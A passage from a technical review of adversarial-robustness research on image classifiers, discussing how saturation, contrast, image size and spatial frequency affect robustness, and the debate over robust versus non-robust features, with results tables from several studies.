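| MNIST, smoothed, s = 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, level 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
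| CIFAR-10, original (level 2) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, level 3 | 94.5% | 82.9% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, level 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10, level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, level 64 | 89.6% | 79.5% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10, binarised | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Saturating the original CIFAR-10 images to level 16 lowers clean accuracy under standard training by about 2 percentage points and raises robust accuracy under adversarial training by 36. At level 16, the attack can change the network's answer on fewer than 2% of test images, so nearly all the remaining errors are ones the network makes without an attack. Saturation also narrows the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, which the previous section attributed partly to a shortage of data. On the original images, robust accuracy was 90.3% in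 training and 43.2% in testing. At level 8, with the same number of images, it was 99.8% and 78.1%.

PGD may overstate robustness, but on MNIST Ding and colleagues also trained networks with a method that proves an upper limit on the error any attack within the budget can cause. The limit was 3.0% on binarised digits and 37.7% on the original ones. They have no such proof for the saturated colour images.

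### Possible reasons for the effect

One hypothesis is that binarised images are harder to attack because every pixel value is 0 or 1, the ends of the permitted range, so an attacker can move it in only one direction. Ding and colleagues tested this by letting PGD move values below 0 and above 1. Robust accuracy on binarised CIFAR-10 fell only from 79.7% to 79.4%, so the restriction explains almost none of the robustness.

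Another hypothesis is that saturation affects robustness by moving the classes further apart, but distance alone does not explain the effect. Across most of the altered datasets, robust accuracy rose with the average L2 distance between classes. But it still varied when Ding and colleagues shrank the pixel range of the original and binarised digits until their class distances matched those of digits smoothed with s = 3. At these matched distances, robust accuracy was 94.6% on the original digits, 98.6% on the binarised digits and 91.3% on the smoothed ones.

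Another possible explanation, which Ding and colleagues did not test, is that adversarial training taught the networks to ignore the shades between black and white. The 8-bit pixel values closest to mid-grey are 127/255 and 128/255. Saturation at level 8 moves them to about 32/255 on either side of mid-grey, four times the attack budget. No attack can then move a value across the middle, so rounding each value to black or white recovers the binarised image, as in Schmidt and colleagues' black-and-white model. Standard training on binarised images gives 80.3% clean accuracy. Robust accuracy from level 8 upwards is between 78% and 80%, and the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained networks is also about 80%, although standard networks reach 93% at level 8 by using the shades in between. Rounding is less reliable on original images, because 16 of the 256 possible values are close enough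 to the middle for an attacker to push them across.

If this is right, saturation offers little protection as a preprocessing step, because an attacker who alters the image before the classifier saturates it can still push pixel values across the middle of the range. Ding and colleagues treat the saturated images as a new dataset, so their attacker starts from images that are already saturated. They do not propose saturation as a defence.

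Their experiment with brightness is closer to what happens in practice, because cameras and software brighten or darken images all the time. They applied a gamma mapping:

mapped x = x^γ

with γ from 0.6, which brightens the image, to 1.4, which darkens it. Clean accuracy after standard training stayed almost constant. After adversarial training, both clean and robust accuracy varied considerably with γ. The budget was 8/255 throughout, although the mapping changes how much a shift of that size means. At γ = 1.4, small differences between pixels near 0.2 shrink by about a quarter, while those near 0.8 grow by more than a quarter.

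Making a classification task harder does not always make robustness harder to achieve. Ding and colleagues ran an edge detector over Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing, to make a second version containing only outlines. The outlines lowered clean accuracy under standard training from 92.7% to 88.3%, but raised robust accuracy under adversarial training from 65.3% to 86.6%. The outlines are binary images, so this result fits the rounding explanation too.

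### Contrast and the units of the budget

Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, varied the contrast of images in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and ImageNet. They used standard training to fit a new network at each contrast level (half, normal and double). They attacked each network with FGSM, PGD, BIM (repeated small FGSM steps) and DeepFool, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary. The L-infinity budgets were 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. They tested each attack against the undefended network and against two defences that smooth the input before classification, JPEG compression and total variance minimisation (TVM).

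Networks trained on higher-contrast images usually had higher robust accuracy. On MNIST, clean accuracy was about 98% at every contrast. Under attack at a budget of 2/255, undefended networks trained on half-contrast digits scored 7 to 8 points below the others. The gap reached 33 points under FGSM at 16/255. Doubling the contrast gained only 2 to 4 points over normal digits at the smallest budget. Results on Fashion-MNIST were similar, and robustness mostly rose with contrast on both CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet, every undefended network fell below 5% accuracy, which was too low for a comparison. With TVM, higher contrast improved ImageNet accuracy under every attack and budget.

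Pan and Zufelt suggest that higher contrast makes edges and other useful details easier for a network to recognise. A simpler explanation may account for part of the effect. They used the same budgets at every contrast and mention no rescaling. Changing contrast by a factor c usually means

new x = m + c · (x − m)

where m is a fixed grey level. At half contrast, all differences between pixels are half as large, so a change of 8/255 is as large relative to the image as 16/255 was before. A network that first restores the contrast also doubles the attacker's changes. Unless values hit the limits of 0 and 1, its robust accuracy at 8/255 on half-contrast images is therefore exactly that of the original network at 16/255 on normal images. Each budget in the study is double the one before, so the study already contains the data for a fair comparison: half contrast at one budget against normal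 contrast at the next. Pan and Zufelt do not report it.

A change of units would also explain why doubling the contrast helped so little on MNIST, where most values are already 0 or 1 and cannot move further apart. It does not explain why double contrast sometimes did worse than normal contrast on the CIFAR datasets at 16/255, or why normal contrast did worst under BIM and PGD on ImageNet with JPEG compression. Strong contrast also removes detail by cutting values off at 0 and 1, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 74.6% to 72.2% when the contrast doubled.

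Pan and Zufelt recommend choosing a good contrast as a preprocessing step that takes little computation. As with saturation, this would not help if the attacker altered the image before this step.

### Digits and objects in the same picture

MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ in what a network must recognise as well as in how the images look. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, tried to separate the two. They enlarged the digits to 32 by 32 pixels and gave them three colour channels, so that identical networks could train on either dataset. They then blended each digit with a CIFAR-10 image:

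blended image = 0.5 · digit + 0.5 · CIFAR-10 image

Some networks learned to name the digit in these blends, and others the object. The networks had one of three architectures: LeNet, a small convolutional network; ResNet50, a much deeper one; or a network with a single hidden layer of 7,500 units. For each architecture, 20 networks were trained on each dataset and task, starting from the same 20 sets of random weights so that differences in initial weights could not favour one dataset. All training was standard, and the only attack was FGSM.

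Their robustness measure, R, is the average accuracy over all budgets from 0 to 0.3, divided by clean accuracy:

R = 1 / (0.3 · f(0)) · ∫ f(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to 0.3

Here f(ε) is the accuracy at budget ε. If accuracy falls in a straight line from 80% to zero at a budget of 0.15 and stays at zero, R is 0.25. Dividing by clean accuracy keeps a network from looking fragile just because it is less accurate, but a useless network can still have a high R. A network that always gives the same answer has 10% accuracy at every budget, so its R is 1.

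| Architecture | MNIST digits | Digits in blends | Objects in blends | CIFAR-10 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.521 | 0.255 | 0.087 | 0.097 |
| ResNet50 | 0.572 | 0.296 | 0.084 | 0.139 |
| One hidden layer | 0.313 | 0.150 | 0.023 | 0.034 |

These are averages for fully trained networks. On blended images, R was roughly three to six times as high for digits as for objects. The images were of the same kind for both groups, so the task must matter. But FGSM is a weak attack, and a stronger one could change the ratio.

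Kunhardt and colleagues conclude that the image distribution matters too, because networks did worse on blended images than on the originals. But blending also halves the contrast of each digit while the budgets stay the same. A network that ignored the CIFAR-10 half and restored the digit's contrast would in effect face budgets twice as large, up to 0.6. If it classified hardly any digits correctly beyond an effective budget of 0.3, its R would be about half the MNIST value, or 0.26, 0.29 and 0.16 for the three architectures, close to the measured 0.255, 0.296 and 0.150. Lower contrast might therefore account for nearly the whole drop for digits, without any effect from the more complex background. Blending each digit with plain grey instead of a CIFAR-10 image would test this.

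The networks were also trained on both datasets, one after the other. Training on CIFAR-10 before MNIST slightly raised the final R on MNIST for the network with one hidden layer (0.321 compared with 0.313), slightly lowered it for LeNet (0.503 compared with 0.521) and made no significant difference for ResNet50. In every case, the last dataset affected R far more than the first.

### Image size

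Larger images contain more detail, but they give an attacker more pixels to change. Pan and Zufelt halved and doubled the width and height of the MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR images, and used ImageNet images 56, 112 and 224 pixels wide. Without a defence, the smallest MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images were the most robust in all but one case. On CIFAR-100, the original 32-pixel images did best under every attack and budget. Pan and Zufelt suggest that 16-pixel images lose details needed to tell 100 similar classes apart, while 64-pixel images give the attacker more options. They found similar trends on CIFAR-10, but had to start the networks for resized images from weights trained at 32 pixels, because training from scratch never exceeded 65% accuracy. On ImageNet, undefended accuracy was between 0% and 3.1% at every size.

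With JPEG or TVM, accuracy was generally higher on larger images at small budgets, but it also fell faster as the budget grew. On 14-pixel digits, TVM reduced accuracy more than the attack did at budgets up to 8/255, presumably because smoothing such a small image removes much of what identifies the digit. On ImageNet with JPEG, accuracy on the 224-pixel images was very low at budgets of 8/255 and above. Pan and Zufelt describe no attack that takes the compression into account, so these defended accuracies may be too high.

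DeepFool was an exception. With either defence, accuracy against it hardly depended on the budget or, for the digits and clothing, on image size. DeepFool changes an image only just enough to cross the decision boundary, so a larger budget adds nothing, and slight smoothing may be enough to undo the change. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports a similar difference between attacks for a detector that flags attacked images. As images grew from 32 to 128 pixels, the detector caught FGSM, BIM, PGD and AutoAttack more easily, while DeepFool and C&W remained as effective.

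Image size might matter because, as the linear example in the first section showed, the damage from an L-infinity attack grows with the sum of the absolute weights. In a deep network, the gradient plays the role of the weights. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures before training, the sum of the gradient's absolute values grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Enlarging a square image from 56 to 224 pixels wide gives 16 times as many inputs and so about four times the vulnerability. Training may change this, but *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) found that vulnerability also rose with resolution in trained networks that told dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels. The estimated number of independent ways in which the images vary stayed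 the same across these resolutions.

A robust classifier is still possible when images are enlarged. Suppose each pixel becomes a block of four identical pixels. A classifier can average each block to recover the small image, and under an L-infinity budget of ε, no average changes by more than ε. The classifier is then exactly as robust on the large images as on the small ones. The extra vulnerability of networks trained on enlarged images therefore comes from what they learn.

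Replacing each pixel with four copies doubles the L2 distance between any two images, so a fixed L2 budget becomes half as large relative to those distances. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) therefore scales its L2 budget in proportion to image width and leaves its L-infinity budget unchanged. Its adversarially trained networks were most robust to L-infinity attacks when the test images were 256 pixels wide, not at the smallest size. This is compatible with Pan and Zufelt's result, because they used standard training and trained a new network for each size, whereas here only the test images changed.

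There is no known replication from 2025 or 2026 of the saturation, contrast or blending experiments on larger models, although one may exist. The closest recent work, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), is on image size. It used PGD on images from 64 to 400 pixels wide and included networks built on CLIP. Adversarial training produced the most robust network at every size on every dataset, except at 400 pixels on one dataset, where a CLIP-based network with JPEG compression did best.

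### Spatial frequency

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. A pattern's spatial frequency is how rapidly it alternates between light and dark across the image. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual shading, and high frequencies carry sharp edges and fine texture. A low-pass filter keeps only the low frequencies, which blurs the image, and a high-pass filter keeps only the high ones.

People rely mainly on low frequencies to recognise things, so it seems plausible that a network trained to do the same would be more robust. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, tested this without adversarial training. They added a penalty to the usual loss:

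loss = L(x, y) + λ · ‖ f(x) − f(x_low) ‖²

Here f gives the network's logits and x_low is the blurred image. The penalty pushes the network to give the same output with and without fine detail. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the best such network had a robust accuracy of 0.41 under PGD at a budget of 0.03. On CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, robust accuracy was zero at every filter strength tested. This is the reported gap of up to 0.41 for the same constraint on different data.

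Bernhard and colleagues' explanation is that the useful information in house numbers (SVHN) lies mostly in the low frequencies, whereas in CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet selection it extends across the whole range. In support of this, blurring the test images lowers the accuracy of standard networks much less on SVHN than on CIFAR-10. When they removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10 and trained with the penalty, robust accuracy rose from zero to as much as 0.11. Adding a second penalty, for differences between the outputs on the original and high-pass images, gave robust accuracy of up to 0.36 on the ImageNet selection and 0.12 on CIFAR-10, but only 0.30 on SVHN.

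Each dataset had a different network architecture, so the gap is not purely an effect of the data. The gap also depends heavily on the filter. On SVHN, robust accuracy was 0.41 when the filter kept a 12 by 12 block of frequencies, and zero when it kept a 20 by 20 block. The penalties also improved robust accuracy when combined with adversarial training. On SVHN, the best combination raised robust accuracy from 0.54 to 0.66 and lowered clean accuracy from 0.93 to 0.92. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy from 0.55 to 0.60 with no loss of clean accuracy.

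In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured which frequencies attacks exploit, using the same architecture, ResNet-18, for every dataset. On CIFAR-10, attacks on standard networks relied mainly on high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted them towards low ones. On ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet, attacks relied on low and middle frequencies even before adversarial training. This difference between datasets remained when they shrank the larger images and when they switched to VGG-16, so neither image size nor ResNet-18 explains it.

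Maiya and colleagues also removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies from the training images. Accuracy on normal images fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Evidently, CIFAR-10 networks can rely on fine detail much more than ImageNet networks can. This matters for defences that blur or compress the input, because many of their early successes came from CIFAR-10. The survey by Xiong and colleagues reports that adversarial training makes networks rely more on low frequencies and leaves them more exposed to low-frequency attacks. But according to Maiya and colleagues, this shift is specific to CIFAR-10, and on the two larger datasets adversarial training improved robustness across the whole frequency range.

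## Training on images stripped of fragile features

The experiments on contrast and saturation altered visible properties of the training and test images in the same way. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, altered only the training images. They tried to remove every pattern that a small perturbation can reverse, to see whether standard training would then produce a robust network.

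### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. A feature might measure how furry an animal looks, or how strongly a faint pattern of pixels is present. They assume two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1.

- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if the average of y · f(x) is at least ρ. In other words, it correlates with the label.
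- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if the average of [ min over δ within the budget of y · f(x + δ) ] is at least γ. It still correlates with the label after the worst allowed perturbation.
- A useful feature is non-robust if it fails this test for every γ of zero or more. An attacker can then reverse its correlation with the label.

For example, let f measure the strength of one fixed pattern, divided by the standard deviation s of that strength across images. A perturbation of L2 length ε along the pattern shifts f by ε/s. Suppose two patterns each have a usefulness of 0.6, and an attack uses ε = 0.5. The first is a broad contrast between light and dark with s = 5. The attack lowers its usefulness by 0.1, to 0.5, so the feature is robust. The second is a faint texture with s = 0.1, and the attack lowers its usefulness by 5, to −4.4. Both patterns predict the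 label equally well on clean images, so standard training does not penalize a model for using the faint one.

Adversarial training does have a reason. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes of normally distributed data with opposite means. A standard classifier weights each independent direction by its mean divided by its variance, so low-variance directions can get very large weights. Under small L2 budgets, adversarial training in effect replaces each variance v with

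v/2 + 1/λ + √( v/λ + v²/4 )

where 1/λ is close to zero for tiny budgets and larger for bigger ones. At 1/λ = 0.1, a variance of 4 becomes about 4.2, which hardly matters. A variance of 0.01 becomes about 0.14, which cuts the weight of that direction by a factor of nearly 14. The classifier thus gives up some useful information. In the view of Ilyas and colleagues, this loss of information explains why robust training needs more examples, as Schmidt and colleagues had found.

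### Rebuilding each image from a robust network's representation

Nobody can list the features of a real photograph and delete the fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues instead used an adversarially trained network as a filter, on the assumption that it relies mainly on robust features. Their procedure for CIFAR-10 was as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially, using seven-step PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5.
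2. Take a training image x, say of a dog, and record g(x), the values in the network's last layer before the class scores. These values are the network's representation of the image.
3. Pick another training image at random, say of a ship, and change its pixels by gradient descent for 1,000 steps to minimise ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖, where x_r is the changing image.
4. Label the result "dog" and put it in the new training set.
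5. Train a new network on the new set with standard training, then test it on ordinary images.

The starting image is chosen at random so that whatever remains of the ship does not help predict the label "dog". The method assumes that gradient descent does not change features outside the representation. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built a second dataset in the same way from a standard network's representation. They also made versions of both datasets using random noise as the starting image.

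| Training images | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt with robust network, from images | Standard | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt with robust network, from noise | Standard | 84.1% | 48.3% | 29.4% |
| Control, from images | Standard | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
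| Control, from noise | Standard | 45.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

Rebuilding the images raised robust accuracy at a budget of 0.25 from 4.5% to 48% and lowered clean accuracy by about 10 percentage points. The test images and the type of training stayed the same, and the control images gave almost no robustness, so the gain must come from what the robust network put into the training images. New networks with other architectures gave the same results, which makes it unlikely that the images simply encode the first network's weights.

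The method still requires adversarial training in step 1. Ilyas and colleagues compare it to distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another, but the new network is much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Part of this loss comes from the difference between rebuilt and ordinary images. At a budget of 0.25, the new network's robust accuracy was 77.3% on the rebuilt images it had trained on, 62.5% on test images rebuilt the same way and 48.3% on ordinary test images.

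### Which attacks the rebuilt dataset withstands

Ilyas and colleagues checked the 48% figure with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with 1,000 steps on the C&W loss. Accuracy levelled off at 48.27% under both attacks. But both used an L2 budget of 0.25, which is a change of only about 1/255 per pixel value if spread evenly.

In *Not So Robust after All* (2024), Garaev, Rasheed and Khan tried more attacks. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 from noise using two adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks, one trained against L2 attacks and the other against L-infinity attacks. The table compares standard training on the rebuilt images with these two networks.

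| Attack | Norm and budget | Rebuilt images (L2) | Adversarial training (L2) | Rebuilt images (L-infinity) | Adversarial training (L-infinity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.3% | 91% | 73% | 87% |
| PGD | L1, 0.5 | 81% | 91% | 73.1% | 87% |
| PGD | L2, 0.25 | 48.3% | 82% | 41.4% | 81.3% |
| PGD | L2, 0.5 | 20.2% | 75% | 19.5% | 66.3% |
| PGD | L-infinity, 0.025 | 16.8% | 54% | 15.5% | 68.3% |
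| C&W | L2, 0.25 | 21.9% | 86% | 51% | 81% |
| DeepFool | L2, 0.25 | 12.4% | 12.7% | 13% | 11.1% |

The L1 attack with a budget of 0.5 had no effect on any of the networks. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so this budget is tiny when spread over 3,072 values. Under PGD with an L2 budget of 0.25, the networks trained on rebuilt images kept roughly half their accuracy, but they kept far less at an L2 budget of 0.5 or under the L-infinity attack.

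Garaev and colleagues conclude that L-infinity attacks are much harder to resist than L2 attacks. Much of this difference comes from the size of the budgets. Changing every value by the full L-infinity budget of 0.025 produces an L2 norm of about 1.39, more than five times the L2 budget of 0.25. They also found that successful L-infinity attacks change most values by nearly the full amount. The rebuilt images therefore seem to protect against very small perturbations, and the poor L-infinity results do not by themselves show that the norm matters.

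The study did include C&W, with mixed results. Accuracy under C&W was 21.9% on the L2 version and 51% on the L-infinity version. It was also 51% for an Inception V3, another convolutional network, trained on rebuilt images. The attack ran for only ten steps and had a stated budget, which C&W normally does not have. The 21.9% is hard to reconcile with the 48% that Ilyas and colleagues found using the C&W loss on a similar dataset.

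The DeepFool row is doubtful because it implies that an L2 change of 0.25 fools even the adversarially trained networks on almost 90% of images. Elsewhere in the study, DeepFool needed a mean L2 change of 1.37 to fool the adversarially trained L2 network. The attack probably ignored the stated budget. Some of the PGD runs were also too weak. The adversarially trained Inception V3 kept 37.8% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image plain grey if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

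Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, also report that networks trained on rebuilt images have limited robustness under AutoAttack in the L-infinity norm. The gain on very small L2 perturbations is well supported, but it does not extend to L-infinity perturbations of the usual size.

### Images that look mislabelled

The other construction of Ilyas and colleagues keeps the fragile features and makes the visible ones useless or misleading. They took each training image x, chose a new class t and used PGD to find a nearby image that a standard network C assigns to t:

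x_adv = the image x′ with the lowest loss L_C(x′, t), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Ilyas and colleagues then labelled x_adv as t. The L2 budget was 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broader ones. To a person, the resulting images look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. They trained a new network on these images with standard training and measured its accuracy on normal test images with correct labels.

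The class t was chosen in two ways. In the random version, each image gets a random class. In the shifted version, each class is replaced by the next one in the list, so every dog gets the class "frog" and every frog gets the class "horse".

| Training images | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
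| Shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The shifted version gives the more striking result because the visible content of the training images consistently points to the wrong label. A network that learned what a dog looks like from these images would label every dog a frog. Yet on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, the trained network gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label only 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, the pattern reversed, with 5.8% correct labels and 65.5% shifted ones. Small perturbations made with a robust network apparently add few fragile features to learn from.

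These are clean accuracies, and the experiment was not meant to produce a robust network. The closest evidence on robustness comes from the control dataset above, which also preserves the features of a standard network. Training on it gave 0.8% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.25 and 0.0% at 0.5.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured a flaw in the random version. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random labels make its correlation with the label zero. If the attack then moves the feature by 0.1 towards each new label, the correlation becomes 0.1, and a network can learn from the robust feature. With shifted labels, the same change moves a correlation of −1 to −0.9, so the feature still points to the wrong class. Goh trained a linear classifier using only ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set when trained on the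 random version, but only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, when trained on the shifted version. The shifted version's 43.7% is therefore better evidence for useful non-robust features than the random version's 63.3%.

The shifted version also deals with a gap in the formal definition. Ilyas and colleagues concede that a useful robust feature combined with a useless fragile one can count as a single useful, non-robust feature. Fooling the network would then require reversing only the useless part. A new network trained on the resulting images would learn nothing that helps it classify ordinary images, but the networks in the experiment did learn something that helps.

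In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argues that the result is a special case of learning from another model's errors. He trained a network on a completely mislabelled dataset without altering the images, and the network still did well on the original test set. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) attribute both results to the same process. If a model wrongly labels a horse on grass as a frog because frogs often appear against green backgrounds, a new network can learn from that error that green suggests "frog", which is often true. They argue that adversarial errors could teach a network about ordinary images only if the perturbations altered features that are useful for classifying those images.

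Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, obtaining 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the random-label method to medical images and concludes that useful nonrobust features are common there too.

### Adversarial examples that use no predictive feature

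Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Useful non-robust features would explain this, because networks trained on the same kind of data are likely to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on shifted-label images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images.

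Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used the same link to build adversarial examples that contain no useful features. He calls them bugs, meaning quirks of one trained network that do not reflect any property of the data. His attack changes each PGD step to lower two losses at once:

L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(f_i, x, correct class)

Here f is the network under attack and the f_i are ten other networks trained on the same data from different random weights. The attack looks for a change that fools f while the others still classify the image correctly. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it fooled f on 98.6% of images, almost as often as ordinary PGD (99.6%). But when Nakkiran tested the altered images on a newly trained network, only 0.8% produced the target label, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

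He then repeated the shifted-label experiment with both kinds of adversarial example.

| Attack used to make the training images | Correct labels on the test set | Shifted labels on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L-infinity 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A network trained on his examples learned almost nothing from the perturbations and instead learned the wrong labels from the visible content. Adversarial examples without useful features therefore exist and are easy to find.

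Nakkiran also built a dataset with no non-robust features in any intuitive sense. Each image is all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear rule on this data withstands L-infinity attacks of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 examples, including those with wrong labels, misclassified almost every test image under attacks of 0.01. After a single pass through the data, the same network was still robust. Fitting the wrong labels evidently made the decision boundary so irregular that it ran close to nearly every image.

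In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues, the same six researchers who wrote the original paper, accept that such bugs exist and say they never meant to deny it. They had also acknowledged this in a footnote to the original paper. They claim that useful non-robust features are at least partly responsible for adversarial examples, so removing every bug from a model would not make it robust. They do not blame the dataset alone, since some architectures might be unable to learn a given fragile feature. They also point out that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other networks and that a new network trained on them learns nothing useful, which strengthens the link between transfer and features.

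The reply is less secure on which features networks follow more. Engstrom and colleagues note that networks trained on shifted labels followed the fragile features more than the visible ones, 43.7% to 16.2%. But in Nakkiran's run with ordinary PGD and an L-infinity budget, the network followed the visible features more, 40.4% to 23.7%. Which features dominate depends on the attack and probably on the architecture, since he used a ResNet-18.

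Li and colleagues raise a different objection. They accept that non-robust features help a supervised classifier but doubt that these features are useful for other kinds of learning. They made two versions of TinyImageNet, a robust one rebuilt from the representations of a robust network and a non-robust one rebuilt from those of a standard network. They trained several kinds of model on each version, then measured accuracy with a linear classifier on each model's learned representations. With supervised training, the non-robust images gave 65% of the accuracy that ordinary images gave, and the robust images gave 88%. With a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images, the figures were 14% and 86%.

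Li and colleagues therefore call non-robust features shortcuts specific to one way of learning. But they extracted the features from a supervised classifier, so their result may partly reflect that choice. A diffusion model might rely on different fragile features. Either way, supervised classifiers use these features, and attackers can exploit them.

### How often attacks use predictive features

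Since both sides accept that both kinds of adversarial example exist, what remains open is how common each one is. Crawford and colleagues propose a measure based on Nakkiran's idea. For each network under attack, they train four more with the same design and method but different starting weights, and average their outputs to get f̃. They then compute

score = JS( f̃(x), f̃(x_adv) ) / average of JS( f̃(x₁), f̃(x₂) )

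JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The average in the denominator is over pairs of ordinary images, x₁ from the original class and x₂ from the class the attack produced. If an attack turns a dog into a "cat" with a score of 1, it has changed the four networks' output as much as replacing the photograph with one of a real cat would. A score near zero means the attack exploited a quirk of a single network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

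To test whether low scores indicate bugs, they made examples with an attack like Nakkiran's. Networks trained on these examples with shifted labels reached only 7.8% accuracy on ordinary test images, compared with 33.4% for normal PGD examples. These examples were also fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, 86% of them went back to the correct label, whereas 95% of PGD examples kept the target label.

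Crawford and colleagues then attacked a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on SVHN with 100-step L-infinity PGD. They compared standard training, adversarial training at 8/255, and standard training on images rebuilt with Ilyas and colleagues' method. The table gives robust accuracy at two budgets and, in brackets, the share of successful attacks with a score below 0.10.

| Dataset | Training | Budget 5/255 | Budget 8/255 |
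|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 0.7% (14.5%) | 0.7% (0.2%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 78.8% (42.8%) | 61.6% (36.6%) |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard, rebuilt images | 9.3% (30.9%) | 2.0% (9.6%) |
| SVHN | Standard | 17.5% (21.5%) | 4.0% (10.3%) |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 82.1% (14.2%) | 63.2% (9.4%) |
| SVHN | Standard, rebuilt images | 37.5% (22.9%) | 12.7% (14.0%) |

Bugs are most common when the budget is small. Against the standard CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of successful attacks at 1/255 scored below 0.10. At larger budgets, PGD mostly changes features that the other networks also use. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the share of bugs was 3.5% at 32/255, where robust accuracy was 1.4%.

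The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low when the network's weights shift slightly, reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 on CIFAR-10 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But it did not make the features harder to attack. The average L2 change needed to alter them was 0.38 with or without it, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

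### Why rebuilt images give less robustness than adversarial training

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training gives 61.6% robust accuracy, while standard training on rebuilt images gives 2.0%. Li and colleagues took this kind of gap as a sign that robust features alone are not enough for robustness. The gap might also arise because rebuilding the images removes the non-robust features but leaves the network exposed to bugs.

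Crawford and colleagues reject this explanation because most successful attacks on the network trained on rebuilt images had high scores. They conclude that the network had gone back to using non-robust features. A rough calculation from their figures supports this conclusion at 8/255. Bugs account for about 10 of the roughly 26 percentage points that the adversarially trained network loses between clean and robust accuracy, but only about 8 of the roughly 82 points that the network trained on rebuilt images loses.

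At 5/255, however, bugs account for about 23 points of the loss with rebuilt images and about 4 with adversarial training, so they would explain nearly 20 points of a 70-point gap. The number of images vulnerable to bugs cannot actually fall as the budget rises, because any change allowed at 5/255 is also allowed at 8/255. PGD keeps lowering the target class's loss after the label has changed, so at larger budgets it alters features even where a bug would have been enough. The score describes the adversarial example that PGD found, and it probably understates how many images have a bug nearby.

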